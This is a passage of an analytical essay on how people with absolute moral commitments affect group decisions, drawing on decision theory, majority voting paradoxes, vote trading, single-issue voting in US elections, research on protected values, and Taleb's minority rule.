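When a group adds lexical pairs, a risk threshold limits the cases in which absolutists decide the outcome, but a single absolutist can still decide it. Suppose an absolutist's first entry is 0 if the risk is below her threshold and −1 if it is above. If two of the three tolerate a 1% risk and the third tolerates only 0.05%, both versions of the substitute exceed the third member's limit. If going without medicine is safe enough for her, the group goes without because of her alone. If all three tolerate 1%, none of them objects and everyone gets the full-strength version.

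### Judging whole plans

Another way to deal with the skiers is to apply the threshold to everything a person does over time. Each shot may be permissible on its own, but once the marksman has fired the first, the second would take him over the threshold.

Huemer replies that this would abolish the courts. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a court convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the threshold. This court would be extremely cautious, yet a million convictions at its limit would punish about ten innocent people on average, and the chance of punishing none would be less than 1 in 20,000. The policy as a whole would therefore be forbidden.

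It is also unclear whose acts should count toward the total risk. If everyone's acts count, each conviction anywhere makes the next one harder to justify. If only a person's own acts count, a juror who has already helped convict a possibly innocent person needs stronger evidence in her next trial than a fellow juror who has not.

Tarsney instead judges each choice separately. He argues that absolutists already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they don't trade off violations between occasions. For the marksman with one bullet, he says a single movement can carry out two choices, just as pressing one button could both send a friend a white lie and steal money for charity. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, he has just one choice, and shooting becomes forbidden. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

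He also shows how hard it is to stop a series of permitted risks from becoming a permitted violation:

1. Someone may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others.
2. A thousand people may therefore each do this independently.
3. One person may do it a thousand times in her life.
4. She may do all thousand acts at once.
5. She may carry out the thousand choices by pressing a single button.
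6. She may press the button even if it is her only option, so that she makes one choice instead of a thousand.
7. She may still press it if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
8. She may press it even if she knows their names.

By the end, she is knowingly killing ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids. Tarsney thinks rejecting the sixth step is less implausible than rejecting any of the others. Rejecting the third would limit the total moral risk each person may take over a lifetime.

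For a group, such a budget would make absolutists more powerful over time. Suppose a hospital board buys medicines that each carry an independent 0.1% risk of containing the ingredient, and its absolutist members accept a total risk of 5%. The board can make 51 purchases, for a total risk of 4.97%, but a 52nd would exceed the limit. From then on, if the board adds up lexical pairs, a single absolutist can block every further purchase that carries a risk, even though her convictions and the medicines are the same as before.

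### A large finite penalty

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with a finite weight W, a violation with probability p counts with weight p × W. This fits *threshold deontology*, on which a prohibition holds until the good at stake is large enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a ban on killing an innocent person except to save at least a thousand others. One can represent this ban by treating a killing as a thousand times as bad as letting someone die, which would make a 1% risk of killing worth taking to save more than ten people.

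The case of the two skiers is no longer a problem if the theory adds up the penalty for each innocent person killed. Two shots have twice the expected penalty of one and save twice as many people, so if each is justified alone, both are justified together. The number of bullets the marksman uses also makes no difference.

This solution lets other people outweigh the absolutists' demand. If each of the three absolutists has a penalty of M, the full-strength version adds 0.0003M to the group's expected penalty but provides 699.3 more units of benefit. The group therefore chooses it unless M exceeds 2,331,000.

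The deciding share also depends on the risk. With a penalty of 1,000, the share is 0.3% when the cheap medicine certainly contains the ingredient, and it rises to 30% when the chance is only 1%. If the chance is below 0.3%, the group chooses the cheap medicine even if every member has that penalty.

Tarsney objects that using finite values loses most of what made theories with strict moral constraints distinctive. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls using them a "Faustian Gamble". He proves that if each good adds the same value whatever else is true of the act, no theory can both keep an absolute constraint and maximise expected value, because enough goods will always outweigh the constraint.

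Huemer would accept this, since he sees no evidence that a prohibition is absolute rather than very strong. His reply is a good one for someone deciding what to believe. But a group that uses a finite penalty to represent a member's absolute view replaces her view with a different one.

### Lee-Stronach's proposals

In his 2018 paper, Lee-Stronach keeps lexical pairs but ignores outcomes with negligible probability. With a cut-off of 0.2%, the group ignores the risk of contamination for both versions of the substitute and buys the full-strength one. With a cut-off of 0.05%, it counts both risks and again buys the weak version.

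Martin Smith objects that the result depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Suppose we ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 50 million, and we hand a friend a random pill from a pile of 100 million, of which one is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. (The paper has 10 million pills, but its probabilities fit 100 million.) The chance of handing over the poisoned pill is 1 in 100 million, so we can ignore it. If ten pills are poisoned, the chance of handing over one of them is 1 in 10 million, which is too high to ignore. But if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a 1 in 100 million chance and we can ignore all ten. If we list every harmless pill separately as well, we can ignore every outcome and there is nothing left to evaluate.

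Lee-Stronach anticipated this last difficulty and proposed ignoring an outcome only if it is unlikely relative to the act's most likely outcome. At least one outcome then always remains, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict. Barrington (2022) also discusses this problem in *Deontological decision theory*. In a group, the problem gives power to whoever lists the outcomes. An official could enter contamination as one outcome with a probability of 0.11%, or as eleven outcomes of 0.01% each, one for each production line. With a cut-off of 0.05%, the absolutists' objection would count only if contamination were entered as a single outcome.

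Smith would ignore abnormal outcomes, which would need a special explanation, rather than merely improbable ones. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, so we may ignore it. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile would need no special explanation, however finely we divide the outcomes. This solves the problem of division, but it makes risks from pure chance very hard to tolerate. One poisoned pill in 100 million would still count, because picking that pill needs no more explanation than picking any other. If the forbidden ingredient turned up at random in one batch in a billion, a single absolutist could still block the substitute.

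In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends two rules that don't ignore small risks, one of which is the lexical rule. He shows that, because this rule always allows the least risky option, it meets the conditions usually set in this debate, including that some risky acts are permissible and some are not. The rule still leads to choosing the weak medicine over the full-strength one, and he acknowledges that it lets any prospect of doing right defeat any prospect of doing good. He justifies this by arguing that good results have moral value only if the act respects other people. This explains well why happiness gained by torturing a child might count for nothing, but less well why an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 should cancel the value of a medicine.

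The other rule caps the value of the lesser good. Lazar and Lee-Stronach used ordinary expected utility theory to defend absolutism in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. No number of lives saved then justifies an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify any risk of killing one that is below 10%.

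The ceiling's obvious drawback is that each further person saved has to count for less than the one before. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2023), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, argue that bounding lesser goods in this way raises "myriad problems". Even so, the ceiling comes closest to how many absolutists behave, since they refuse to kill for any benefit but still drive cars, which carries some risk of killing someone.

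In a group, the effect depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies only within each absolutist's own values, her demand is absolute in her own ranking but has only finite weight against the other members' benefits. With a penalty of 1,000 each, three absolutists defeat the cheap medicine in a group of 100, but they lose in any group of more than 1,000, because the other members' benefits add up without limit. If the group instead caps the total benefit to all its members at 100, a single absolutist can block any medicine with more than a 10% risk of containing the ingredient, even in a group of a billion.

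## Majority voting when several issues are decided together

When a majority decides one issue, each vote counts the same, whether it comes from a grave conviction or a mild preference. When people vote on several issues as a package, they have to consider which issue matters most to them, so the strength of their views affects the result. This can help absolutists, because they will give up everything else in a package to avoid one violation of their commitment.

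Suppose a town of 100 voters is considering three proposals: to buy the medicine with the forbidden ingredient for its clinic, to open its shops on the day of rest, and to build a road across a burial ground. Forty voters want all three. Twenty consider the medicine absolutely forbidden, another 20 feel the same way about opening the shops, and another 20 about the road. Each of these 60 objectors likes the other two proposals.

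All three proposals pass by 80 to 20 if the town votes on each separately, but they lose by 60 to 40 if it has to adopt all three or none. An objector values adopting all three at (−1, 2), where the second entry counts the proposals she likes, and adopting none at (0, 0), so she votes against the package.

But "none" loses the next vote. Only the 20 who object to the ingredient oppose adding the medicine by itself, so it passes by 80 to 20. The shops and then the road pass by the same margin, and the town is back to all three proposals, where it started.

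| Current policy | Alternative | Votes for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| All three proposals | None | 60 |
| None | Medicine | 80 |
| Medicine | Medicine and shops | 80 |
| Medicine and shops | All three proposals | 80 |

A legislature could run into this problem through its ordinary procedure. Suppose a bill contains all three proposals. Motions to delete them one at a time fail by 80 to 20, and then the whole bill fails by 60 to 40. If the 40 supporters expect this, they can choose which minority to satisfy, for example by deleting the road. The 20 who object to the road will then vote with them, so the deletion and the shorter bill each pass with 60 votes.

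The package can fail even if the objectors aren't absolutists. If each proposal is worth one unit to anyone who likes it, an objector with a penalty of M votes against the package whenever M is above 2, so penalties of 2.1 and two million lead to the same vote. Absolute commitments matter more when there are more issues. Suppose there are 17 proposals and each one is absolutely unacceptable to a different three people. Each would pass by 97 to 3 on its own, but the package would lose by 51 to 49. With finite penalties, this would happen only if M were above 16. Objectors who give their commitment lexical priority would vote against the package however many issues it included.

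### Why no package is stable

The voters in this example have *separable* preferences, meaning that what they want on one issue doesn't depend on how the town decides the others. Not all preferences are separable. Miller points out that two public works may each have little value without the other.

If preferences are separable, nobody is indifferent on any issue and no issue is tied, only the issue-wise majority can be a Condorcet winner. The proof is short:

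1. Take any other package, and switch one issue on which it has the minority's side to the majority's side.
2. By separability, everyone in that majority prefers the new package, so it beats the old one.

Miller (1992) proves this in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, as a version of a theorem that Joseph Kadane published in 1972. In the town, a majority supports each of the three proposals, but adopting all three loses to adopting none, so there is no Condorcet winner.

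Adopting all three proposals beats six of the seven other packages and loses only to adopting none, which loses to the other six. If the town chose the package that wins the most pairwise votes, known as the *Copeland winner*, it would adopt all three proposals, and none of the objectors would get their way.

### Coalitions of minorities

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs described how voters who are in the minority on different issues can together form a majority for a package of their unpopular positions. He called this a *coalition of minorities*.

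Miller worked out when such a coalition can succeed on two issues. Suppose 60% of voters support each of two proposals, and people's views on one are unrelated to their views on the other. Then 36% support both, 16% oppose both and 48% support only one. To defeat the pair, the 16% need another 34% of voters, or about 71% of those with mixed views, to care more about the proposal they oppose than the one they support. The coalition cannot succeed if most voters support both proposals, or if at least half of those with mixed views care more about the one they support.

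With two proposals at 80% support, at least 60% of voters must support both, so a coalition of minorities cannot outvote them. With three, the share that supports all of them can be as low as 40%, as in the town. That share is larger when the minorities overlap. If the same 20 people objected to all three, the package would pass by 80 to 20.

A similar reversal can happen when everyone cares about all the issues equally. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most voters can be on the losing side of most issues, which is now called *Anscombe's paradox*. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) illustrates it with five voters and three issues. Two voters want "yes" on everything, and each of the others wants "yes" on a different single issue. "Yes" therefore wins every issue by three to two,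 but the other three voters, a majority, each lose on two issues and would prefer "no" on everything. In the town, by contrast, adopting all three proposals gives every objector what she wants on two of the three issues, and she opposes the package only because the third matters more to her.

*Ostrogorski's paradox* is named after a Russian critic of political parties. In Miller's version, a party that takes the majority side on every issue loses to one that takes the minority side on every issue, even though voters care about all the issues equally. Baharav and colleagues use the name for any case in which some package of positions beats the package made up of the majority position on each issue.

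They also extended a result by Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé about when this can't happen. The result requires that all voters give the issues the same weights, and that the issues can be lined up, with some restated in the negative if necessary, so that each voter says "yes" to everything from one end up to some point and "no" to the rest. Four voters are enough to make such an ordering impossible: one who says "yes" to three issues, and three who each say "no" to a different one. The town has exactly these four kinds of voter, so its unrelated prohibitions don't fit on a single left–right scale.

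### When voters rank the issues differently

Absolutists gain from package votes only if they disagree with other voters about which issue comes first. Suppose everyone has lexical preferences and ranks the issues in the same order. Each voter then compares the issue-wise majority with another package by looking at the most important issue on which the two differ. That issue is the same for everyone, and most voters prefer the majority's side of it, so the issue-wise majority beats every other package. If all 100 voters in the town considered the medicine the most important issue, the three proposals would beat "none" by 80 to 20.

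In *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*, Lang, Mengin and Xia discuss a more general version in which a voter's view on an issue may depend on how the group decides more important ones. If the voters rank the issues in the same order of importance and their number is odd, there is still always a Condorcet winner. The group can find it by voting on the issues in that order, with each vote taking the earlier results into account.

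When voters rank the issues differently by importance, a majority can prefer another outcome to the one reached by voting on each issue separately. This can happen with only three voters and two issues. For example, the first voter wants "yes" on both issues and considers the first more important. The second wants "no" on the first issue and "yes" on the second, and considers the second more important. The third wants "no" on both and also considers the second more important. Majority voting on each issue gives "no" on the first and "yes" on the second. But the first and third voters both prefer "yes" on the first and "no" on the second, because each then wins on the issue that matters most to them.

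The same question arises when positions on an issue lie on a scale. In a model by Michael Taylor, voters compare two candidates on one issue first and use the next only to break ties. In *Finding the majority-rule equilibrium under lexicographic comparison of candidates*, Bhadury, Griffin and colleagues (1998) extended this model to voters who rank the issues differently. They also let voters reject a candidate outright for being too extreme on any one issue, which is close to how an absolutist would vote. An equilibrium in these models is a position that no other position beats, and they proved that in general none exists. Equilibria resembling the median position exist only in special cases.

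### Personal weights

Another way to describe how much people care is to have each voter divide one unit of weight among the issues. In Baharav and colleagues' model, a voter supports a package if the issues on which she agrees with it together carry more than half of her weight. The majority side of an issue is then the side with more total weight, even if fewer voters support it.

If all voters use the same weights, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the issue-wise majority on more than half of the total weight. This is not guaranteed when voters have their own weights. Suppose 50 voters want "yes" on both of two issues and put 91.8% of their weight on the first. Another 51 want "no" on the first and "yes" on the second, and put 88.2% of their weight on the first. "Yes" wins on the first issue by 45.9 units of weight to 45, but the 51 voters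 are a majority and will reject any package that includes it. Every package with majority support therefore contradicts the issue-wise majority on the first issue, which carries 90% of the total weight. Baharav and colleagues show that other weights can bring this figure arbitrarily close to 100%.

In 1983, Carl Wagner proved that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majority side averages at least three quarters of the votes across the issues. Baharav and colleagues extended his rule to voters who each assign their own weights to the issues. If more people oppose the issue-wise majority than support it, its supporters are less than half of the voters. Supporters can agree with it on all of the weight they assign, but everyone else agrees with it on at most half, so average agreement is less than three quarters.

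When voters give the issues personal weights, the three-quarters rule applies to the share of weight, not the share of voters, so the town's 80% support for each proposal is not enough to satisfy it. Suppose the 40 supporters weight the issues equally, while each objector puts 51% of her weight on the proposal she can't accept and splits the rest equally between the other two. "Yes" then has 69.4% of the weight on every issue, which is less than three quarters, and the package of all three loses by 60 to 40.

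If each objector puts almost all her weight on her own prohibition, "yes" has only about 40% of the weight on each issue, so the weighted majority on each issue is against adoption. Adopting nothing also beats adopting everything in the package vote, so the paradox disappears, and each of the 60 objectors avoids the proposal she can't accept. An objector votes against the full package whenever she puts more than half her weight on her prohibition, but whether the result counts as a paradox depends on the exact weight.

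### Do cycles protect minorities?

Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, notes that many writers, particularly political scientists, saw the lack of an equilibrium as a weakness of majority rule. A society without one might keep changing its policies forever. In the town, the final policy depends on which vote comes last, so whoever sets the order of votes has great power over the outcome.

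Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, points out a conflict between this view and pluralism, the theory that democracies are stable when people belong to many overlapping groups. The patterns of preferences that pluralists consider stabilising are essentially the ones that produce cycles. In his later paper, Miller argues that such patterns might keep a democracy stable because they spread political satisfaction more evenly and give people who lose a reason to keep taking part, since another coalition may reverse the result.

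He measures a voter's satisfaction by counting the issues on which the voter is on the winning side. Suppose there are two issues, each decided by 60% to 40%. If the same people win both times, 60% of voters win on both issues and 40% lose on both. If views on the two issues are unrelated, 36% win on both, 48% win on one and 16% lose on both. The average voter wins 60% of the time in both cases, but the average distance from that figure is 48 percentage points in the first case and 29 in the second.

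This measure works badly for absolutists. When the town adopts all three proposals, every objector wins on two of the three issues, which is better than the average voter does in Miller's example. Yet all 60 objectors consider the outcome worse than having no proposals at all. Miller accepts that spreading satisfaction equally may not make a democracy stable unless people are also reasonably satisfied.

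The second reason, that losers can hope to reverse the result, is stronger. Suppose the town has already adopted all three proposals. Under majority rule, the 60 objectors can join forces and repeal them. If repeal required two thirds of the vote, they could not. A two-thirds rule also would not have stopped the town from adopting the proposals one at a time, since each had 80 votes. Such a rule is usually meant to protect minorities, but here it would take away their only protection. Requiring 81 votes would block new violations but make existing ones almost impossible to end.

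Even so, the protection may be brief. After the repeal, 80 voters would support bringing back the medicine alone. Someone who objects to the ingredient would then have (−1, 0), worse than the (−1, 2) she had before the repeal. If she expects this, she may prefer to leave things as they are. A chance of reversal is also worth more when the town can undo the decision, as with opening the shops, than when it can't, as with building a road through a burial ground.

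The cycle may also never start, because people first have to find a package that would defeat the current policy. Baharav and colleagues proved that determining whether any package is a Condorcet winner is computationally hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, even when everyone cares about all the issues equally. They see this as an advantage, since opponents can't call a vote on a package they haven't found. Absolutists who are open about their commitments have an easier search, because they can start with the package that rejects everything any of them considers forbidden.

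### Vote trading

Minorities can also form a coalition deliberately when the issues come up separately. In *vote trading*, people vote against their own preferences on some issues in return for other people's votes on issues they care about more. The three groups of objectors in the town could agree to vote against all three proposals. Each proposal would then fail by 60 to 40, the same margin as in a vote on the package. Every objector would give up two proposals she likes to stop the one she can't accept.

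Such agreements are hard to keep. If the town votes on the road first and rejects it, the road's 20 opponents have what they wanted and could break their promise. If they then voted for the medicine and the shops, both would pass 60 to 40. The 40 supporters could also make them a better offer from the start, by promising to vote against the road if its opponents vote for the other two proposals. This deal would give the road's opponents (0, 2) instead of (0, 0). The logic is the same as in the cycle, with promises in place of successive votes.

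Vote trading responds to intensity differently from adding up values. If each proposal is worth one unit to everyone who likes it, the three groups gain from agreeing to reject all three proposals when the penalty M is above 2, but this raises the town's total value only when M is above 4. With a penalty of 3, the 60 objectors gain one unit each and the 40 supporters lose three each, so the total falls by 60. A successful trade shows that the traders care more about one issue than about the others they gave up, but not that they gain more than everyone else loses.

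The three absolutists in the medicine example are too few to win through a coalition of this kind unless many other minorities join them. But their votes may decide other questions. Suppose the 97 others split 49 to 48 over where to build a clinic. The three can offer to vote with the 48 on the clinic if the 48 vote for the costlier substitute, and the two groups then win both votes by 51 to 49. Each of the 48 loses three units of value under the substitute, so they gain from the deal if their preferred site is worth more than that to them. The 49 can make a similar offer, which lets the three choose between offers. Under these conditions, 3% of the group can decide the medicine policy by majority vote. If the others had split 60 to 37 over the clinic, the three could not have changed the result and would have had nothing to trade.

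## Single-issue voters and elected politicians

In most democracies, people vote for politicians, who then decide the issues. Each candidate takes positions on many issues, but a voter has only one vote to judge them all. A *single-issue voter* supports whichever candidate is better on the issue she cares about most. Most people on the other side of that issue vote based on other issues, so a politician can disappoint them on this one without losing their support. One small group may therefore be enough to sway a politician's position, whereas a coalition of minorities needs several groups to join forces.

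### When a concession pays

Suppose the medicine example applies to a whole country, where 3% of voters have an absolute objection to the cheap medicine. Two parties disagree about taxes, and every voter values getting their preferred tax policy at 20 units. If both parties promise the cheap medicine, everyone votes based on taxes, and the election is tied 50–50.

If one party then promises the costlier substitute, all the objectors vote for it, and it wins by 51.5% to 48.5%. The other voters lose 3 units each from the substitute, but they care more about taxes, so none of them changes sides. Even if some did, the party would still win as long as it lost less than 1.5% of the electorate to its rival, or about 3% of its other supporters. The rival has the same reason to promise the substitute. Once both have promised it, neither can withdraw the promise without losing the objectors, and the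 country gets the substitute although 97% of voters prefer the cheap medicine.

An objector with a finite penalty of M gains M − 3 units from the substitute, so she bases her vote on medicine whenever M is above 23. But the substitute has the higher total value only if M is above 100. If M is between 23 and 100, the parties' promises therefore lower the country's total value.

Elections also limit what an absolute demand can achieve, because the voter who makes it has only one vote to give or withhold. If one party leads by ten points, 3% of voters can't change the result. A party gains no votes by conceding to one group if the concession drives away an equally large group with the opposite demand.

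### Governors who can't run again

*How Elections Matter* (List and Sturm, 2006) models single-issue voters and tests the model on US state governors. In the model, left-wing and right-wing voters care only about public spending, while "green" and "brown" voters care only about environmental policy. A governor who privately opposes a green policy may adopt it anyway if the extra chance of re-election is worth more to him than following his convictions. He no longer has this incentive in his last permitted term.

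Governors' policies changed when term limits prevented them from running again. Policies became less green in states with large environmental groups and greener in states with small ones. If governors simply made less effort in their final term, the change should go in the same direction everywhere. The effect was also weaker for governors with overwhelming support. But governors in a final term have often already won re-election, so they may differ from first-term governors in more than their incentives.

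### Senators close to an election

US senators provide a better comparison because in any Senate vote some are close to an election and others are not. They serve six-year terms, and a third of the seats come up for election every two years. *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2021) compared senators at different points in their terms, as well as each senator's votes over time.

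In their model, a politician votes on an issue early in her term and again near its end, and voters know more about the later vote. Suppose she would vote against her convictions only if doing so raised her chance of re-election by more than two percentage points. If siding with a determined minority gains her one point early in the term and three points late, she follows her convictions first and the minority later. If the minority were half as strong, the gains would be 0.5 and 1.5 points, and she would never side with it. If it were three times as strong, they would be three and nine points, and she would always side with it. Her votes therefore change during the term only if the minority is of intermediate strength.

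Bouton and colleagues assumed that Democrats generally favour gun control and Republicans generally oppose environmental regulation. The table shows how these politicians' votes change in the last two years of a term.

| Issue and party | Years | Comparing different senators | Following the same senator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns, Democrats | 1994–2012 | 7.0 to 8.5 points more pro-gun | About 10 points more pro-gun |
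| Environment, Republicans | 1971–2012 | 1.7 to 2.2 points more pro-environment | 1.3 to 1.4 points more pro-environment |
| Reproductive rights, both parties | 1997–2012 | No significant change | No significant change |

Tom Harkin, a Democrat from Iowa, voted pro-gun only once in this period, in 2008. It was the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms.

The effect on guns is large for an issue that fewer than 2% of Americans named as the country's most important problem in 2017, but it is much smaller than the difference between the parties. Republicans were about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote pro-gun. The effect is also somewhat uncertain, because most estimates that compare different senators are significant only at the 10% level, though those that follow the same senator reach the 5% level.

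Bouton and colleagues expected no change on reproductive rights because strong minorities on both sides cancel each other out. The estimates that follow the same senator over time rule out an effect as large as the one on guns, but not one as small as the effect on the environment.

The changes also disappeared among senators who were retiring or whose last winning margin was in the top 10%. This is consistent with a re-election motive, but the evidence from these groups is weaker than it appears. For retiring Democrats, the margins of error on gun votes are wide enough to allow a substantial change in either direction.

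The size of the minority mattered roughly as the model predicts. Bouton and colleagues measured the pro-gun minority in each state by subscriptions to gun magazines, and found that Democrats changed their votes only where subscriptions were neither very low nor very high. For Republicans' votes on the environment, they used membership of green organisations. The effect again disappeared where membership was highest, but not clearly where it was lowest.

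### How candidates learn who cares

Politicians can't directly observe how much people care, and anyone who wants a concession has a reason to exaggerate. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, argues that people credibly show how much they care by giving up time or money, such as by donating, volunteering or attending rallies.

His basic model has two voters who want one policy and a third who wants the opposite. Getting her preferred policy is worth 1 unit to a voter who cares little and a larger amount, β, to one who cares a lot. Each voter's choice between the candidates depends partly on chance, and the more she cares about the policy, the more it affects her choice. Candidates who only want votes therefore side with the minority voter when she cares more than the other two combined.

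In one equilibrium, only the minority voter ever takes costly action. The action must cost at least 1 unit, because a voter who cares little would not bear that cost for a policy worth 1 unit to her. In another equilibrium, the cost is lower and the majority voters also take action if they care a lot. If β is above 5, this second equilibrium gives the three voters more total value on average than an election without costly action, but it leaves the majority voters worse off. In *Theory and Model Results* (2022), a chapter of his book *Frustrated Majorities*, Hill stresses that candidates sometimes side with the majority even when the minority is intense.

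Hill's rule for candidates is the same as adding up values, so in the medicine example candidates would promise the substitute if M were above 100. But this holds only while the chance of winning a voter's support rises in proportion to how much she cares. Once a candidate is certain of her vote, a larger M adds nothing. Willingness to make sacrifices also can't separate absolutists from people who merely care a lot, since both would make them.

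### The 2013 background-check vote

The usual example of a determined minority defeating a majority is the US Senate's rejection of wider background checks on gun buyers in April 2013, four months after the murder of twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The proposal would have required checks before sales online and at gun shows. According to Gallup's *Senate Defeats Background Check Measure, Which 91% of Public Supports. Why?*, 91% of Americans said they would vote for a law requiring checks on all gun purchasers. President Obama, quoted by Bouton and colleagues, said the proposal failed because its opponents "make sure to stay focused on this one issue during election time".

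But most senators supported the proposal. The U.S. Senate's record shows 54 votes in favour and 46 against. Real support was 55, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013), because the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, switched to "no" only to keep the right to call another vote. The proposal failed because it needed 60 votes. Party leaders had agreed to this requirement about three years earlier, according to Roll Call's *How 37 Percent of the Nation Still Rules in 100-Member Senate* (2013). The minority could demand 60 votes on controversial measures, and in return it would not use endless debate to block everything else. If each senator represents half of a state's population, the 45 real opponents represented 37% of the country.

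Some senators probably did vote against the proposal because they feared single-issue voters. Besides Reid, four Democrats opposed it, and Roll Call reports that three who faced elections in conservative states the next year thought they could lose if they supported it. But even if Reid and all four had voted in favour, the total would have been 59, one short of the 60 needed. The other 41 opponents were Republicans, whose party generally opposed gun control anyway.

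The 60-vote requirement also blocked measures that gun owners wanted. On the same day, a proposal to make states recognise some concealed-carry rights from other states failed with 57 votes, and one on veterans' gun rights failed with 56. With the same votes under simple majority rule, the Senate would have adopted both of these proposals and the background checks. It would still have rejected a ban on assault weapons, which got 40 votes, and limits on large magazines, which got 46. But some senators might have voted differently if 51 votes had been enough.

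The 91% figure probably also overstates how many people wanted this particular law. Gallup found that only 58% wanted stricter gun laws in general. When four states later held referendums on background checks, between 48% and 63% voted in favour, according to a pollster writing in The Hill, who blames the complicated legal wording of ballot questions for the gap between polls and votes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reports that Maine rejected expanded checks by 52% to 48% in 2016. In a referendum people vote on one issue alone, so a majority can't lose because its members chose a candidate for his tax policy, though determined opponents may still be more likely to turn out.

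Since 2013, the federal government has both tightened and loosened gun policy. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 tightened background checks on buyers under 21, clarified which sellers must have a licence and therefore run checks, and funded state crisis programmes. It passed the Senate by 65 to 33, and The Trace (2022) calls it the first significant gun reform to pass the chamber in nearly three decades. Fewer than a third of Republican senators supported it, according to Fortune (2022).

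Under President Trump, the federal government has since moved to loosen gun rules. NPR's *Gun rights groups see 'golden age' under Trump administration* (2026) reports 34 proposed changes to regulations, many of which reduce paperwork or formally end rules that courts had already blocked. It also reports federal lawsuits against gun restrictions in Colorado and Denver. Johnston's *Gun Owners Must Vote So Congress And Trump Can Continue To Deliver* (2026), written for the lobby group Gun Owners of America, credits gun owners' votes in 2024 for such changes. But Trump had campaigned on gun rights, so the changes are poor evidence that single-issue voters can influence politicians who disagree with them.

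### Whether absolute values bend

A voter who decides on a single issue cares more about it than about anything else at stake in that election. She doesn't necessarily give it lexical priority, since she might still accept a small violation of her commitment for a much larger benefit than any candidate offers.

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define protected values as absolute values that people resist trading off against others, especially economic ones. They found that people who resisted such trade-offs also tended to care less about the size of a violation and to deny that any trade-off was necessary. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues describe experiments by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 2000 in which proposals to exchange sacred values for money provoked moral outrage and attempts at "moral cleansing". These reactions suggest that people are sincere, but not that they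 would refuse every benefit, however large.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) worried that "one person could dominate a decision by expressing an absolute value". They asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by young children. In 57% of cases, the students said no benefit could justify the act. When the interviewer asked them to look for exceptions, they could think of one for about half of these answers, but they withdrew only about 10%.

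In later experiments, people expressed fewer absolute values when a violation was smaller or less likely. These people may hold a prohibition that applies only above some level of risk, so the result doesn't show that they would accept a large, certain violation. Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, also found that some people would give up a protected value to prevent a loss but not to make a gain.

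Other studies suggest that these values are more stable, or less rigid, than such results imply. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that changing the description of a choice affected people with few protected values but not those with strong ones. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (Bartels and Medin, 2007) found that people with protected values paid less attention to quantities when questioned one way and more when questioned another way.

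It is risky to treat every professed absolute value as lexical. If a group did so when adding up its members' values, one person could overrule everybody else on the basis of a first answer to a survey, even though that person might have accepted an exception after further questions. The mistake matters less in an election, because a politician loses the same vote whether the voter holds the demand absolutely or only cares about it more than taxes.

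## Minorities that never yield in repeated local votes and shared conventions

A small group can also get its way without winning a vote or swaying a politician if its members refuse what everyone else uses and everyone else can accept what they use. The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls this the minority rule in *The Most Intolerant Wins*. By his figures, people who keep kosher are less than 0.3% of US residents, yet almost all drinks there are kosher. They won't drink anything else, while other people can drink kosher lemonade without noticing. A producer who makes only kosher lemonade can therefore sell to everyone without separate stock and shelves.

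### When one supplier serves everybody

Suppose a pharmacy has 100 customers and makes a profit of 100 cents on each packet of the cheap medicine. Three customers refuse it because of the ingredient, and the other 97 would take either medicine at the same price. If the pharmacy sells only the cheap medicine, it earns 9,700 cents. If it sells only the substitute, which costs it 2 cents more per packet, it earns 9,800. Selling both would earn 9,994 cents, minus the cost of handling two products. If that cost is more than 194 cents, the pharmacy will sell only the substitute.

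The pharmacy responds to whether customers will buy, without adding up how much they care. It can ignore a customer who prefers the substitute but would buy the cheap medicine if nothing else were available. If she would rather go without, the pharmacy loses the same sale whether her penalty M is 11, 11 million or absolute.

The minority rule works only if the option the minority accepts costs little more than the alternative. In this example, the pharmacy profits more from stocking the substitute than the cheap medicine only if the substitute costs it less than 3 cents more per packet. That limit is the objectors' share of the customers times the profit on a packet. Taleb accepts that if kosher food cost ten times as much, the rule would fail except perhaps in some very rich neighbourhoods. It would probably also fail in the original medicine example if people bought their own medicine,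 because the substitute is worth 3 units less to each of the other 97 people, and a rival pharmacy could attract them by selling the cheap one.

The minority also has to be spread evenly. Taleb imagines a family of four that eats only food without genetically modified ingredients because the daughter insists on it. Three other families invite them to a barbecue and serve only such food, and eventually the local grocer stops selling anything else. If 3% of people are like the daughter and they are scattered at random, at least one of them will be in about 11% of families of four, 39% of gatherings of four families, and 86% of neighbourhoods of 64 people. But if they all live together, only 3% of families are affected, and a few specialist shops can serve them.

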